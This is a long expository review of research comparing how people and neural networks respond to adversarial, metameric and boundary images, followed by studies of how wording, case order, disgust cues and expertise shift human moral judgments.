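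In most of the experiments, people were told that a machine had labelled each image and were asked to guess the machine's label. The first experiment used 48 nonsense images and offered two labels for each, the one the network had given it and one drawn at random from the other images. People picked the network's label 74% of the time, and 98% of them picked it more often than chance. In a harder version, people chose from all 48 labels. In another, they saw the same 48 labels but were just asked "What is this?" The remaining experiments used images that looked like television static, altered handwritten digits, photographs with a noisy patch in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with misleading textures. Across all the experiments, the share of people who beat chance ranged from 81% to 98%.

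Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the same data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* They objected that the headline figures are percentages of participants, not of answers, so they do not show how often participants agreed with the network. They calculated the average agreement for each experiment, which Zhou and Firestone had reported only for the first.

| Task | People above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by chance |
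|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense image: network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Nonsense image: network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Nonsense image: guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Nonsense image: "What is this?", 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Static: match a label to one of eight images | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digit: choose among nine other digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
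| Photograph with noisy patch: two labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Object with misleading texture: two labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The gap between the columns is widest for the 48-label tasks. Someone picking labels at random would match the network on one of the 48 images on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as above chance, along with half of those who had exactly one. A person who matched the network on two images therefore counted as much as a person who matched it on all 48. On average, people matched it on just under five images, and none of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments matched it on half or more.

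Both columns are correct. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of blindfolded participants would count as above chance under this rule, since 26% would get two or more matches by luck and another 37% would get exactly one. If every participant instead had a one in ten chance of matching the network on each image, about 98% would count as above chance. So we should expect a figure near 90% if almost everyone has the same weak tendency to agree with the network. The first column is good evidence that the tendency exists, and the second shows how weak it is. The tendency is not negligible, though, because 10% is nearly five times the chance level, and people could not have reached it if the images contained nothing they could use.

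### What people were using

A few of the nonsense images looked like what the network labelled them as, such as one labelled "chainlink fence". Many others had a colour or shape that fitted the network's label and other labels equally well. In the 48-label tasks, the network's label ranked ninth or tenth on average by how often people chose it, and for at least three quarters of the images it was not their most common answer. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people used superficial features to rule out most labels and then guessed among the rest.

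They tested this by changing the wrong options. For an image of a fluorescent orange curve, which the network classified as a volcano, they offered people "volcano" alongside "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can involve a bright orange curve. Across ten images with similarly chosen options, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, against a chance level of 25%. Another group saw the same images with wrong options drawn at random and agreed 49.8% of the time. The network had been more than 99% confident in its labels even with all the harder alternatives available to it. It treated the orange curve as enough to identify a volcano, while people could tell only that the picture might show one of several glowing or curved things.

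Agreement also depended on which image represented a category. The evolutionary algorithm had made five images for each label, and the network classified all five with equal confidence. Agreement was well above chance when the experimenters used the image that a separate group of 100 people had judged most like its label, but below chance when they used the one judged least like it. If the network's concept of a penguin were close to ours, we would expect people to find its five penguin images about equally like penguins.

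To check whether these were quirks of one network, the experimenters collected 20 images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. Two networks picked at random agreed on an image more than 90% of the time, but a random network and a random person agreed only about 10% of the time when the wrong options were well chosen. People agreed with each other more than with the networks, so they seem to have shared a way of seeing these images that differed from the networks'.

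### The dispute in the peer review

Firestone reviewed the critical paper, and the journal eLife published the reviews with replies from Dujmović and colleagues. Firestone argued that the experiments were meant to refute the claim that the nonsense images are totally unrecognizable, and that they did. Firestone compared this claim to calling a diet totally ineffective when 95% of dieters lose some weight, which would be wrong even if nobody lost much. Even the critical paper's reanalysis found above-chance agreement in all eight experiments.

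The reply was that Nguyen and colleagues had only claimed that unrecognizable images were possible, and had noted that some of their images were recognizable once one knew the label. A second objection was that Zhou and Firestone had gone beyond the modest conclusion. In their 2019 paper, they described "surprisingly universal agreement" and took the second experiment, in which people preferred the network's first choice to its second, as a sign that people notice more than superficial features. For the golden blob, those choices were "bagel" and "pretzel". But a network that assigns 99% confidence to its first choice gives its second almost no support, so the second need not be the label that people would find hardest to rule out.

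Firestone's more serious complaint was that the researchers in the volcano experiment had looked at each image and picked wrong options that seemed to fit it, so other people would naturally think those options fitted too. This is a good reason not to treat 28.5% as the general rate of agreement, but it is a weaker objection if the question is whether people and networks share categories. A concept of a bagel has to separate bagels from other round golden things, and random alternatives such as "pinwheel" or "roof" hardly test that. Random alternatives therefore overstate agreement, while hand-picked ones understate it.

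The review also improved the evidence. The researchers had originally chosen the most and least recognizable images themselves. They polled outsiders only after the reviewers objected, and the result held up. They added the experiment with ten networks because the reviewers asked whether networks agree with one another.

When Dujmović and colleagues made their own static-like images by following a network's gradient, people matched them to labels no better than chance, and no single image produced agreement significantly above chance. Firestone accepted this result but attributed it to the limits of eyesight. A network receives exact pixel values, whereas people look at a screen through an imperfect eye, so a pattern may be too fine for us to see even if our concepts are the same as the network's. The 2019 paper had already questioned whether anyone could see the gibbon in the altered panda.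 Limited eyesight can explain such cases, but it can't be the main explanation for the rest. One algorithm produced both images that people could match and images that they could not, and networks also fail when someone changes an object's colour or pose, which people can easily see.

Even in the favourable results, people who matched the network's label did not necessarily share its mistake. Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as though it *is* a dog. Their participants, like the network, had to choose one of the labels offered and could not answer "none of these". Somebody who picks "bagel" for a golden blob has noticed a resemblance, but may not believe the picture shows a bagel.

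### Images built to divide two models

Another method starts from two models instead of one. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, built images on which two models confidently disagree. For example, they looked for an image that model A would call a 7 and model B would call a 3. In its simplest form, the score for an image is the smaller of two probabilities:

min { P_A(7 | image), P_B(3 | image) }

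The score is high only if both models are confident. The search starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to raise the score. People who then look at the result can't agree with both models, so at least one model must be wrong about what people see. This method doesn't have to assume that an altered picture keeps its original label, which is a problematic assumption for ordinary adversarial images.

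The experimenters tested nine models of handwritten digits and seven models of small colour photographs, and asked 90 people to rate how likely it was that each image contained each category. When two ordinary classifiers disagreed about an image, people usually saw nothing recognisable in it, which counts against both models. The models that best predicted people's ratings had learned what images of each class look like, as well as which label to give them. No model predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of other people's ratings did. On ordinary digits, the ordinary classifiers did better than the model that was best overall, so agreement with people on familiar images was a poor guide to agreement on strange ones.

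Reznik and colleagues later applied the method to four adversarially trained classifiers. These seemed promising candidates for sharing people's categories, because perturbations made with such networks can change what most people report seeing. The experimenters adjusted the input to an image generator instead of adjusting pixels, which kept the results looking like objects. They made 1,008 images using eight categories, including lions, race cars and container ships. Sixty people took part, with ten judging each image by choosing between the two models' labels without a time limit.

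Each classifier predicted people's choices on the images made to fool it between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The majority choice of the other nine people predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers scored between 45.3% and 54.5% on images that all ten people labelled the same way, and they did no better on answers that people said they were certain of, so ambiguity does not explain the difference.

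The way the experimenters selected the images partly explains these figures. The two targeted classifiers always give opposite answers, and people choose between the same two answers, so each choice agrees with exactly one classifier. The scores of the four classifiers therefore have to average about 50%, however people answer. One classifier could still have scored much higher than the others, but none did. Reznik and colleagues simulated the case in which one of the four drew its categories where people do, and found that it would have scored between 85.5% and 87.9%.

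So the experiment shows that all four classifiers sometimes depart from human categories, but not how often. Four classifiers that agreed with people about nearly every picture could still score 50% here if the search found roughly equal numbers of each one's rare failures.

The images aimed at other models gave a milder and more informative result. On those, the same four classifiers agreed with people between 64.6% and 72.0% of the time. Another 17 adversarially trained classifiers, not used to make the images, agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Measured from the chance level of 50%, these classifiers' agreement with people was a little over half of people's agreement with each other. These are not rates for everyday pictures, because two classifiers of the same general kind had disagreed on every image.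 The more robust classifiers did not agree with people more often than the less robust ones.

### Images that a network cannot tell apart

An adversarial perturbation changes the network's answer while people see the same thing. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for the opposite case, in which the network's response stays the same while people see something different. Metamers are physically different inputs that a system treats as the same, such as mixtures of light that look identical to us although their wavelengths differ.

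To make a metamer for a network, the experimenters fed it a photograph and recorded the activity of the units at one stage of processing. They then adjusted an image of random noise until it produced nearly the same activity at that stage. Everything the network does afterwards depends on that activity, so it processes both images in nearly the same way from there on and gives them the same label. If the network discards only information that people also discard, people should recognise the adjusted image too.

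People sorted ordinary photographs and metamers from ten vision networks into 16 categories. They recognised metamers from the early stages, which closely resembled the original photographs. Recognition fell stage by stage and was close to chance at the last stages. Many of these late-stage images looked like noise, though the networks classified them as readily as the photographs. Three of the first five networks ranked among the top four on a benchmark for predicting brain responses, so a network can predict the brain comparatively well and still produce metamers that people can't recognise. Recognition also fell at later stages for metamers from networks that recognise spoken words.

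Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but never as easy as photographs. Among adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. This makes sense because robustness means that a network keeps its label when a picture changes slightly, which doesn't limit how many unrelated images get the same label. A network might correctly label every slightly altered picture of a bus and still label a lot of noise as a bus.

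Feather and colleagues found that what a network recognises in the noise is mostly peculiar to that network, rather than something that networks in general can see and people can't. Most other networks, like people, could not recognise the late-stage metamers of an ordinary network. Across all the networks and stages, people and other networks largely recognised the same metamers.

People may have similar peculiarities. The experimenters could not check, because their method of making metamers requires access to the system's internal activity. They doubt these peculiarities are unavoidable, since changes to training and design reduced them in networks. *MAME*, a later method, uses people's perceptual feedback to search for metamers.

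### Images on the border between categories

*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* gives the most favourable evidence of overlap between people and networks. The experimenters used an image generator to make about 20,000 handwritten digits. Some were digits that a single network rated about equally likely to be either of two numbers, such as 3 and 7, and others were digits that two networks classified differently. People could answer with any digit from 0 to 9. For nearly 80% of the images, at least four fifths of their answers were one of the two intended digits. People disagreed with each other about more than half of the images.

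People and networks therefore both have trouble identifying many of these images, and they tend to be uncertain between the same two options. This is partly because the generator kept the images close to real handwriting. A handwritten shape halfway between a 3 and a 7 is likely to puzzle any competent reader.

The overlap was much weaker at the level of single images. The rank correlation between one network's uncertainty about each image and the variation in people's answers was only 0.08. After further training on people's answers, the correlation rose to 0.74 on images held back from that training, so the network could learn which digits people find doubtful. With only about six answers per image, the measure of human variation was rough, but this can't explain the correlation of 0.08, because the same measure was good enough to produce the 0.74.

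The experimenters then used the networks they had adjusted to individual viewers to search for images on which two people should disagree, and tested these images on 18 people in pairs. The new images divided the pairs only about 3 percentage points more often than the earlier images had. When people did disagree, however, both gave their predicted answers about 12 percentage points more often. Individual differences in reading digits seem to be real and partly predictable, but this search was far cruder than one that can follow a network's gradient.

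### How much overlap there is

On the images made by Reznik and colleagues, the 17 further classifiers agreed with each other 67.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as they agreed with people. If networks shared a way of seeing that people lack, they should have agreed with each other more often than with people. This result, like the metamer results, suggests that each network's categories are partly shared with other networks and people, and partly unique to that network.

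This would explain why the results vary so much with the choice of images. A search for images that fool one network finds those that depend most on that network's quirks, and agreement with people falls to chance. Images made to fool other networks as well depend less on those quirks, and agreement rises. Quirks of individual networks can't explain everything, though, since Dujmović and colleagues found images that nearly all of their ten networks labelled the same way but people did not. Those networks were all trained on the same standard collection of photographs, and may have learned the same predictive patterns that people overlook.

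People and networks share more visual mistakes than expected by chance, but usually fewer than two people share. They overlap most in the cues that make an image resemble something, such as a colour, a curve or the strokes of a digit. They overlap less when choosing among several similar categories, which is the comparison most relevant to whether their concepts are the same.

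## How wording and order shift human moral judgments

Experimenters can sway people's moral judgments without a neural network, by rewording a case or reordering several cases. Psychologists choose these changes by guessing what might matter, so, as with the images, other changes might have larger effects than the ones below.

### The disease problem

The most famous of these experiments comes from Tversky and Kahneman's paper *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease, that experts expected 600 deaths, and that there were two possible programs for fighting it. One group of 152 people chose between these:

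- Program A: 200 people will be saved.
- Program B: there is a 1/3 chance that all 600 will be saved and a 2/3 chance that no one will.

Another group chose between these:

- Program C: 400 people will die.
- Program D: there is a 1/3 chance that no one will die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 will.

If 200 of the 600 live, the other 400 die, so A and C are the same program, and so are B and D. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) recount in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* that 72% of the first group nevertheless favored A, while only 22% of the second group favored C. Most people avoided the gamble when they read about lives saved but chose it when they read about deaths.

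A change of 50 percentage points is enough to reverse the majority. However, people said which program they favored, not which was morally right, so Demaree-Cotton leaves the disease problem out of a review of moral framing effects. Choosing what to do differs from judging whether it is right, people may process the two questions differently, and questions about preferences seem to produce larger effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, treat the problem as moral because answering it requires deciding what is best to do when other people's lives are at stake.

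People who favor one program need not think the other is wrong, so the 50-point difference doesn't measure a change in what people judge right or wrong. But it would be strange to say people set their moral concepts aside when deciding how many strangers to risk. The experiment is strong evidence that wording affects what people would do about a moral problem, and weaker evidence that it affects what they think is wrong.

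### Saving and killing

Wording affects moral judgments even when people are not choosing between a sure thing and a gamble. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, found a strong effect of saving and killing wordings in dilemmas such as the runaway trolley, where the outcomes are certain. The disease problem does involve a gamble, so its framing effect might arise because people feel differently about risk when they are thinking about losses, but that would not explain the trolley result.

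Horvath and Wiegmann describe a more recent version in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. Carl, standing on a pier, sees a shark heading for five swimmers. He could divert it by making loud noises, but it would then kill a fisherman swimming in its new path. Everyone reads the same story and rates how far they agree that Carl should make the noises. For half of the readers, the statement they rate mentions that this will save the swimmers, and for the other half, that it will kill the fisherman. The story has already given both outcomes, so neither wording adds any information. The wording still significantly affected laypeople's answers. The researchers preregistered the experiment, meaning they committed to a plan before collecting the data.

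Other changes of wording have much smaller effects. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, gave 740 people 15 short stories about trolleys, incest, lying, drunk driving and other subjects. Each participant rated the acts using one of four words. On a nine-point scale, average agreement that the acts were "wrong" was 5.81, compared with 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy". Putting "morally" in front of the word lowered the average from 5.76 to 5.57, mostly because people became more tolerant of disgusting eating habits.

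Even these small differences may not be mistakes, since the four words have different meanings. Someone can consistently think an act was wrong but the person who did it was not to blame. The larger effects seem to come from wordings that draw attention either to the people who would live or to those who would die.

### The size of the average effect

McDonald and colleagues use the term "valence framing effect" for the difference it makes to describe the same outcome in good or bad terms. To find the effect's average size, they searched 3,613 articles and kept 109, which reported 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. They required both descriptions to have the same expected outcome, and left out decisions that affected only the participant, such as whether to have an operation, and experiments that changed people's moods instead of the wording.

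The average effect was *d* = 0.50 when different people read the two versions and 0.67 when the same people read both. These numbers are on different scales. The first compares the difference between groups with how much people's answers vary, and the second compares the average change with how much individual changes vary. The higher number therefore isn't evidence that people are more easily swayed when they see both versions.

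Published studies may exaggerate the effect. In a small study, chance can make an effect look much larger or smaller than it is. If journals accept striking results and reject dull ones, the average published effect will be too large. A standard check is to plot each study's result against its precision. Without this bias, the points should form a symmetrical funnel, with large studies close together and small ones scattered evenly on both sides. McDonald and colleagues found few small studies with weak effects. They also found a cluster of results at the border of statistical significance, which is unlikely to arise by chance. They suspect that journals selected such results, or that researchers adjusted their analyses until the results were significant.

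To correct for this, they used a method called trim-and-fill. It estimates how many studies are missing from the thin side of the funnel and adds imaginary ones that mirror real studies on the other side. This added 93 results, more than a quarter of the new total, and the average fell from 0.50 to 0.22.

The corrected figure depends on assumptions about studies that nobody has seen. Small studies sometimes find larger effects for reasons other than publication bias, such as stronger wordings. Trim-and-fill also works poorly when the true effect differs between studies. The effect clearly differed here, since chance could explain only about a fifth of the variation in the results. McDonald and colleagues put the effect at roughly a quarter to half of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much answers vary, and that range is safer than either number alone.

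To convert these numbers to percentages, suppose that people's leanings toward an option follow a bell curve, and that each person accepts the option if their leaning is strong enough. With *d* = 0.22, if 46% of people accept an option under one wording, about 54% would accept it under the other. With *d* = 0.50, the figures would be 40% and 60%. The percentage would change less on a question that nearly everyone answers the same way. If 95% of people condemned an act, a shift of 0.22 toward tolerance would leave about 92% condemning it. These are differences between groups, so we can't infer from them how many individuals would change their minds.

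By the same calculation, Tversky and Kahneman's 72% and 22% correspond to a *d* of about 1.35. Across published uses of their original problem, the average *d* was 0.55, or roughly 61% versus 39%. Anyone who knows only the famous result will therefore overestimate how strongly wording usually affects people, even before the average is corrected for publication bias.

McDonald and colleagues also checked whether the effect depended on the kind of case and participant. These averages are uncorrected and come from experiments in which different people read the two versions:

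| Comparison | Average *d* | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Original disease problem / all other cases | 0.55 / 0.46 | Yes |
| Lives at risk / no lives at risk | 0.51 / 0.43 | No |
| Students / other people | 0.52 / 0.46 | No |
| In person / online | 0.50 / 0.50 | No |

Most of the results behind the average come from one kind of problem. Of the 243 results in the comparison of cases, 116 used the original disease problem and 91 used a modified version, such as one with a different catastrophe or number of lives at stake. The modified versions averaged 0.53. All cases other than the original problem averaged 0.46, so if every result counts equally, the remaining 36 must have averaged about 0.3. This rough calculation suggests that good and bad descriptions have a weaker effect on other moral questions. Demaree-Cotton's objection also becomes more important, because about 85% of the results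 come from versions of a problem that Tversky and Kahneman posed as a choice.

### The order of the cases

Psychologists often use trolley cases to study the effects of order. These include the original lever case and the footbridge case, in which the only way to save the five is to push someone off a bridge into the trolley's path. In a variant of the footbridge case, pulling a lever drops the person through a trapdoor. Barak Corren (2016) notes that most people say they would not push or drop the person, but they typically say they would divert the trolley.

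People's verdicts on the lever case depend on what they judged before it. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, cite an experiment by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello in which 94% of people who judged this case first found it acceptable to divert the trolley, compared with 78% of those who had just judged the footbridge case. Order made little difference to verdicts on the footbridge case, where 46% found pushing acceptable in one order and 48% in the other. Demaree-Cotton adds that the share who thought diverting the trolley was obligatory fell from 34% to 11% when the footbridge case came first.

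Wiegmann and colleagues found signs of the same pattern in older data. Petrinovich and O'Neill had presented three series of dilemmas in forward or reverse order, and reported that order mattered in the series with only one kind of dilemma but had no major effect in the other two. Wiegmann and colleagues looked at each dilemma separately. In one of the mixed series, average agreement with diverting the trolley, on a scale from −5 to +5, was 2.9 when that case came first and 1.5 when people had already considered killing a healthy person by scanning their brain or removing their organs. Opinions about the scan and the organs hardly changed. Checking 11 dilemmas separately can turn up a difference by chance, so the reanalysis gave a reason to run a new experiment but did not confirm the pattern.

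In the new experiment, Wiegmann and colleagues gave 50 people five cases in which someone called Karl could save three railway workers by causing a stranger's death. Half started with the pushing case and worked through the trapdoor case and two other intermediate cases to the ordinary side-track case, while the other half saw the cases in reverse order. All of them rated on a six-point scale whether Karl should act.

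In the side-track case, 68% of people agreed that Karl should act when the case came first, and 32% agreed when it came last. Its average rating fell from 4.08 to 2.68, while the average for pushing was 2.16 in both orders. Of the 20 people who began by rejecting the push, 17 also rejected the side-track option at the end. Of the 17 who began by accepting the side-track option, 11 rejected the push when they reached it.

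The experimenters also asked a separate group about each case on its own. People who started with the side-track case gave answers close to this group's, so starting with the push altered people's judgments. The intermediate cases may have strengthened the effect, because each one resembled the case before it and gave people little reason to change their answer. Demaree-Cotton warns against relying on the exact figures because only 25 people saw the cases in each order. The question after each case also did not mention morality, although the instructions had.

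Order effects also occur outside trolley cases, though not everywhere. In an experiment by Haidt and Baron that Demaree-Cotton describes, Nick lies about a likely defect to sell a car to a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. Of the people who judged the stranger version first, 88% rated the lie to a friend as worse than the lie to a stranger, compared with 66% of those who judged the friend version first. O'Hara and colleagues found an overall order effect for only two of their six types of story, trolley cases and disgusting eating. Average disapproval in the trolley cases was 3.73 when the side-track case came first and 4.90 when it came last. Order had no clear overall effect on judgments of taboo acts, deceit, drunk driving, or theft and public sex.

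### Why one trolley verdict moves more than the other

Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that people feel a need to justify prohibitions but not permissions. Someone who first rejects the push may think, "You must not kill an innocent person." That principle also rules out diverting the trolley, so the person rejects that too. Someone who first approves of diverting the trolley may never look for a principle, and so have none to apply to the push.

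Lanteri and colleagues attributed the pattern to emotion. In their account, the thought of pushing a person to their death produces a strong reaction that can influence later reasoning but is not easily changed by it. The lever case produces a weaker reaction, so judgments about it are more open to outside influences. The two explanations could both be right, since a principle may carry over only when a strong feeling supports it. Demaree-Cotton also mentions Wiegmann and Waldmann's suggestion that order affects judgments about a case only when its causal structure is ambiguous. None of the order experiments described here measured emotions or justifications, so they do not show which of these explanations are correct.

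They may also be explaining a sharper contrast than really exists. The 2015 experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman was large enough to detect small shifts. About 1,400 people each rated two trolley cases on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Everyone rated the lever case and either the footbridge or the trapdoor case.

| Case | Average when judged first | Average when judged second | Cohen's *d* |
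|---|---|---|---|
| Lever | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Trapdoor | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Footbridge | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

All three ratings moved toward the usual rating of the preceding case. People rated pushing someone as slightly less bad after the lever case, a difference that an experiment with 25 people in each order would probably miss. The footbridge verdict therefore does move, and the question is why it moves less.

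People may feel more strongly about the push, which could explain some of the asymmetry without any special role for prohibitions. Petrinovich and O'Neill had suggested that the strength of an early answer influences later ones. Wiegmann and colleagues reject this idea because they think strong agreement ought to carry over as easily as strong disagreement. But among people in their sample who judged each case alone, disagreement with the push was stronger than agreement with the side-track option. The push averaged 1.95, which is 1.55 below the middle of the scale, while the side-track option averaged 4.45, which is 0.95 above it.

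### Professional philosophers

If wording and order affect people only because the cases are new to them, professional philosophers should be much less affected, because many have taught the trolley cases and thought about whether the differences between the cases matter.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities, and found order effects of similar size in all three groups. The cases concerned trolleys, people whose identical conduct had different results by luck, and harming someone compared with failing to help. For one pair of cases about life preservers, Demaree-Cotton reports that 38% of philosophers with a doctorate who specialised in ethics rated the harmful act and the failure to help as equally bad when the cases came in one order, and 17% did in the other. Among people outside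 universities, the figures were 44% and 33%. In another pair, order made no significant difference to the ethicists' ratings.

The order of the cases also seemed to influence which principles philosophers endorsed. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. This would explain why pushing a person in front of a trolley is worse than diverting the trolley toward one. Among philosophers who had first judged side-effect cases, such as diverting the trolley, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had first judged cases of killing as a means.

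The 2015 experiment, a harder test, had 497 participants with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all doctorates, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Besides the trolley cases, everyone answered a problem about a disease and another about a nuclear accident. One of the two was worded in terms of lives saved and the other in terms of deaths.

On the first of these problems, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when they read about deaths, and 32% when they read about people being saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. The gap was slightly larger for philosophers, but chance could explain the difference. In both groups, the effect was far larger than the corrected average of 0.22. The comparison included nearly 1,400 people, so it avoids the weakness of the small studies that make the published average suspect. Publication bias may explain much of the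 published average but not the effect in disease-type problems.

People's answers to the second problem were closer to those that the opposite wording had produced on the first. They may have been trying to be consistent, or they may have used their first answer as a starting point for the next.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also counted how many people gave both trolley cases in a pair the same rating. Across all participants, 24% rated the lever and the footbridge the same when the lever came first, and 45% did when the footbridge came first. With the trapdoor instead of the footbridge, the figures were 46% and 70%. Order therefore influenced whether people saw a moral difference between two cases, which is what philosophers use such pairs to find out.

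The experimenters asked half of the participants to reflect on arguments for both sides, variants of the case and other ways of describing it, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others over the trolley cases and were less likely to rate the two cases alike (39% compared with 54%). But the effects of order and wording were no smaller for them.

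Philosophers who claimed experience with the cases also did not show smaller order effects than other philosophers. This held for the 77% who said they were familiar with trolley problems and the doctrine of double effect, the 40% who said they had held a stable opinion about them before the experiment, and the 20% who claimed expertise. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two trolley cases alike when the lever case came first, and 56% did when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the shares were 42% and 52%.

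This is weak evidence that specialists are more easily swayed. The comparison included only 99 of them, and the experimenters made many such comparisons, so one or two large differences could easily be luck. Training may even slightly reduce the effect. In one analysis of the trolley ratings, philosophers as a whole showed a slightly smaller order effect than other academics, but the difference was not significant. The experiment does rule out near immunity among philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found this surprising, and remained inclined to think that people with enough expertise would not be much swayed.

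The effect of order on philosophers' endorsement of the doctrine of double effect did not reappear. This time, 59% endorsed it after starting with the lever case and 62% after starting with the other case. However, the cases they saw did influence their view of a different principle, about whether harming someone in person is worse than harming them impersonally. Of those who had judged the trapdoor case, 32% said that harming someone in person was morally better, compared with 22% of those who had judged the footbridge case. So the evidence that irrelevant details affect philosophers' principles is weaker and less consistent than the evidence that they affect philosophers' verdicts on cases.

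Horvath and Wiegmann tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. Together, these significantly affected both groups. The effect was somewhat larger for laypeople, but not significantly so. A moral version of the disease problem influenced both groups most. The ending of the shark story significantly affected only laypeople, which Horvath and Wiegmann see as a real advantage for the philosophers. This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because an effect can be significant in one group and fall just short of significance in another without the groups differing much. Still, it is plausible that training protects people against some kinds of framing and not others.

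### Judging cases singly and together

People's moral preference between two cases can reverse when they judge the cases together instead of separately. Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, tested this in six studies (five preregistered) with 719 participants. One case involved killing one person directly to save many others, and the other involved killing one person indirectly, through some intervening mechanism, to save only a few. People rated the direct killing as worse when they judged the cases separately, but rated the indirect killing as worse when they judged them together.

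One likely reason is that a number is hard to judge in isolation. A reader who sees only one case has little idea whether the number of lives saved is large or small, but can easily recoil from killing someone directly. When the cases are side by side, the difference in lives saved is obvious. Landy and colleagues found the reversal both when different people did the two tasks and when the same people did both, so differences between groups don't explain it.

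When people considered both cases, their judgments also depended on how the question was asked. In a matching task, people typically fill in a number that would make two options equally good, and the experimenter infers their preference from it. Direct killing to save many came out as the better option more often in matching than when people chose between the cases or rated them. How prone people were to these reversals also varied with how much they said they trusted their intuitions.

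Landy and colleagues conclude that people sometimes construct a moral judgment on the spot, depending on the context and the task, instead of reporting one they already hold. Their results count as brittleness if people are answering the same moral question in each task. This seems true of matching and choice, which both measure which of two acts someone thinks is better. It is less clear for separate and joint judgments, because a person who sees both cases learns how many lives the alternative would save and may have good reason to give the numbers more weight.

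## Smells, moods, foreign languages and time pressure

Psychologists have also kept the text of a moral case the same and changed the reader's situation, with a foul smell, a bitter drink or a demand to answer quickly. If these cues swayed judgments, they would be the clearest cases of human brittleness. Someone can defend a reader who is swayed by "400 people will die", because the words draw attention to something real, but a smell in the room has no bearing on the case. Most of the striking early results, which helped spread the idea that almost anything can sway a moral judgment, have not held up.

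### Disgust and cleanliness

Wheatley and Haidt (2005), in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, hypnotized people to feel a flash of disgust whenever they read one ordinary word, such as "often". They then judged misdeeds more harshly when the description contained the word. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, collected all the experiments of this kind they could find and estimated the effect at *d* = 0.53 in the first hypnosis study (45 people) and 0.25 in the second (63 people).

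In 2008 Schnall, Haidt and colleagues tried simpler methods. A novelty "fart spray" had a fairly large effect on the moral judgments of 120 people (*d* = 0.75). The effects were much smaller when people sat at a filthy desk (0.13), wrote about a disgusting experience (0.04) or watched a scene from the film *Trainspotting* in which a man searches a filthy toilet (0.27). In those three experiments, only people who pay close attention to their bodily sensations became harsher. In a pilot study, putting an arm into a gooey substance did not change people's judgments. The experimenters suggested that people discounted their disgust because the goo was so obviously its source. Landy and Goodwin reply that this explanation could excuse almost any failure to find an effect, unless someone specifies in advance how much disgust is too much.

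Schnall, Benton and Harvey reported the opposite effect for cleanliness in the same year. People judged misdeeds less harshly after unscrambling sentences with words about cleanliness, or after watching the *Trainspotting* scene and then washing their hands. The sentence task gave a weak result, with a significant difference for only one of the six stories. In 2011 Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz reported an even larger effect. People who drank a bitter herbal tonic judged six misdeeds, such as shoplifting and eating one's dead dog, far more harshly than people who drank water.

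Other researchers repeated three of these experiments with many more people:

| Cue | Original: people | Original: *d* | Replication: people | Replication: *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words about cleanliness | 40 | −0.60 | 208 | −0.01 |
| Washing hands after a disgusting film | 43 | −0.85 | 126 | 0.01 |
| Bitter drink compared with water | 57 | 1.09 | 1,137 | Below 0.30 |

*Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?* (Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan, 2014) reports the two cleanliness replications. Both used the original materials, were preregistered, and had enough participants for a 99% chance of detecting effects as large as the original ones.

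Schnall objected in *Clean Data* that many people in the replications gave the harshest rating available. They might have gone higher if the scale had allowed it, so a slight softening of their judgment could have left their ratings unchanged. The objection is reasonable, but at most it makes the replications inconclusive. The evidence for the effect would still be two experiments with about 40 people each.

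FORRT's online atlas of replications, *With a Clean Conscience*, makes the record look more even. It counts three of seven attempts to repeat the cleanliness study as failures, three as successes and one as mixed. But one of the successes had only 60 participants, and Johnson and colleagues class it as uninformative because its result did not differ significantly from zero. Another success found the effect only among people who put little effort into the task.

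The bitter drink received the most thorough test. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues combined 11 studies from the United States and Europe in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*. People who drank the bitter tonic rated it 5.8 out of 7 for disgustingness. Yet they rated the misdeeds 70.7 on average on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 68.9 for people who drank water and 71.3 for people who drank something sweet. One analysis found a reliable difference between the tonic and water, but people judged just as harshly after the sweet drink, so disgust is unlikely to be the cause.

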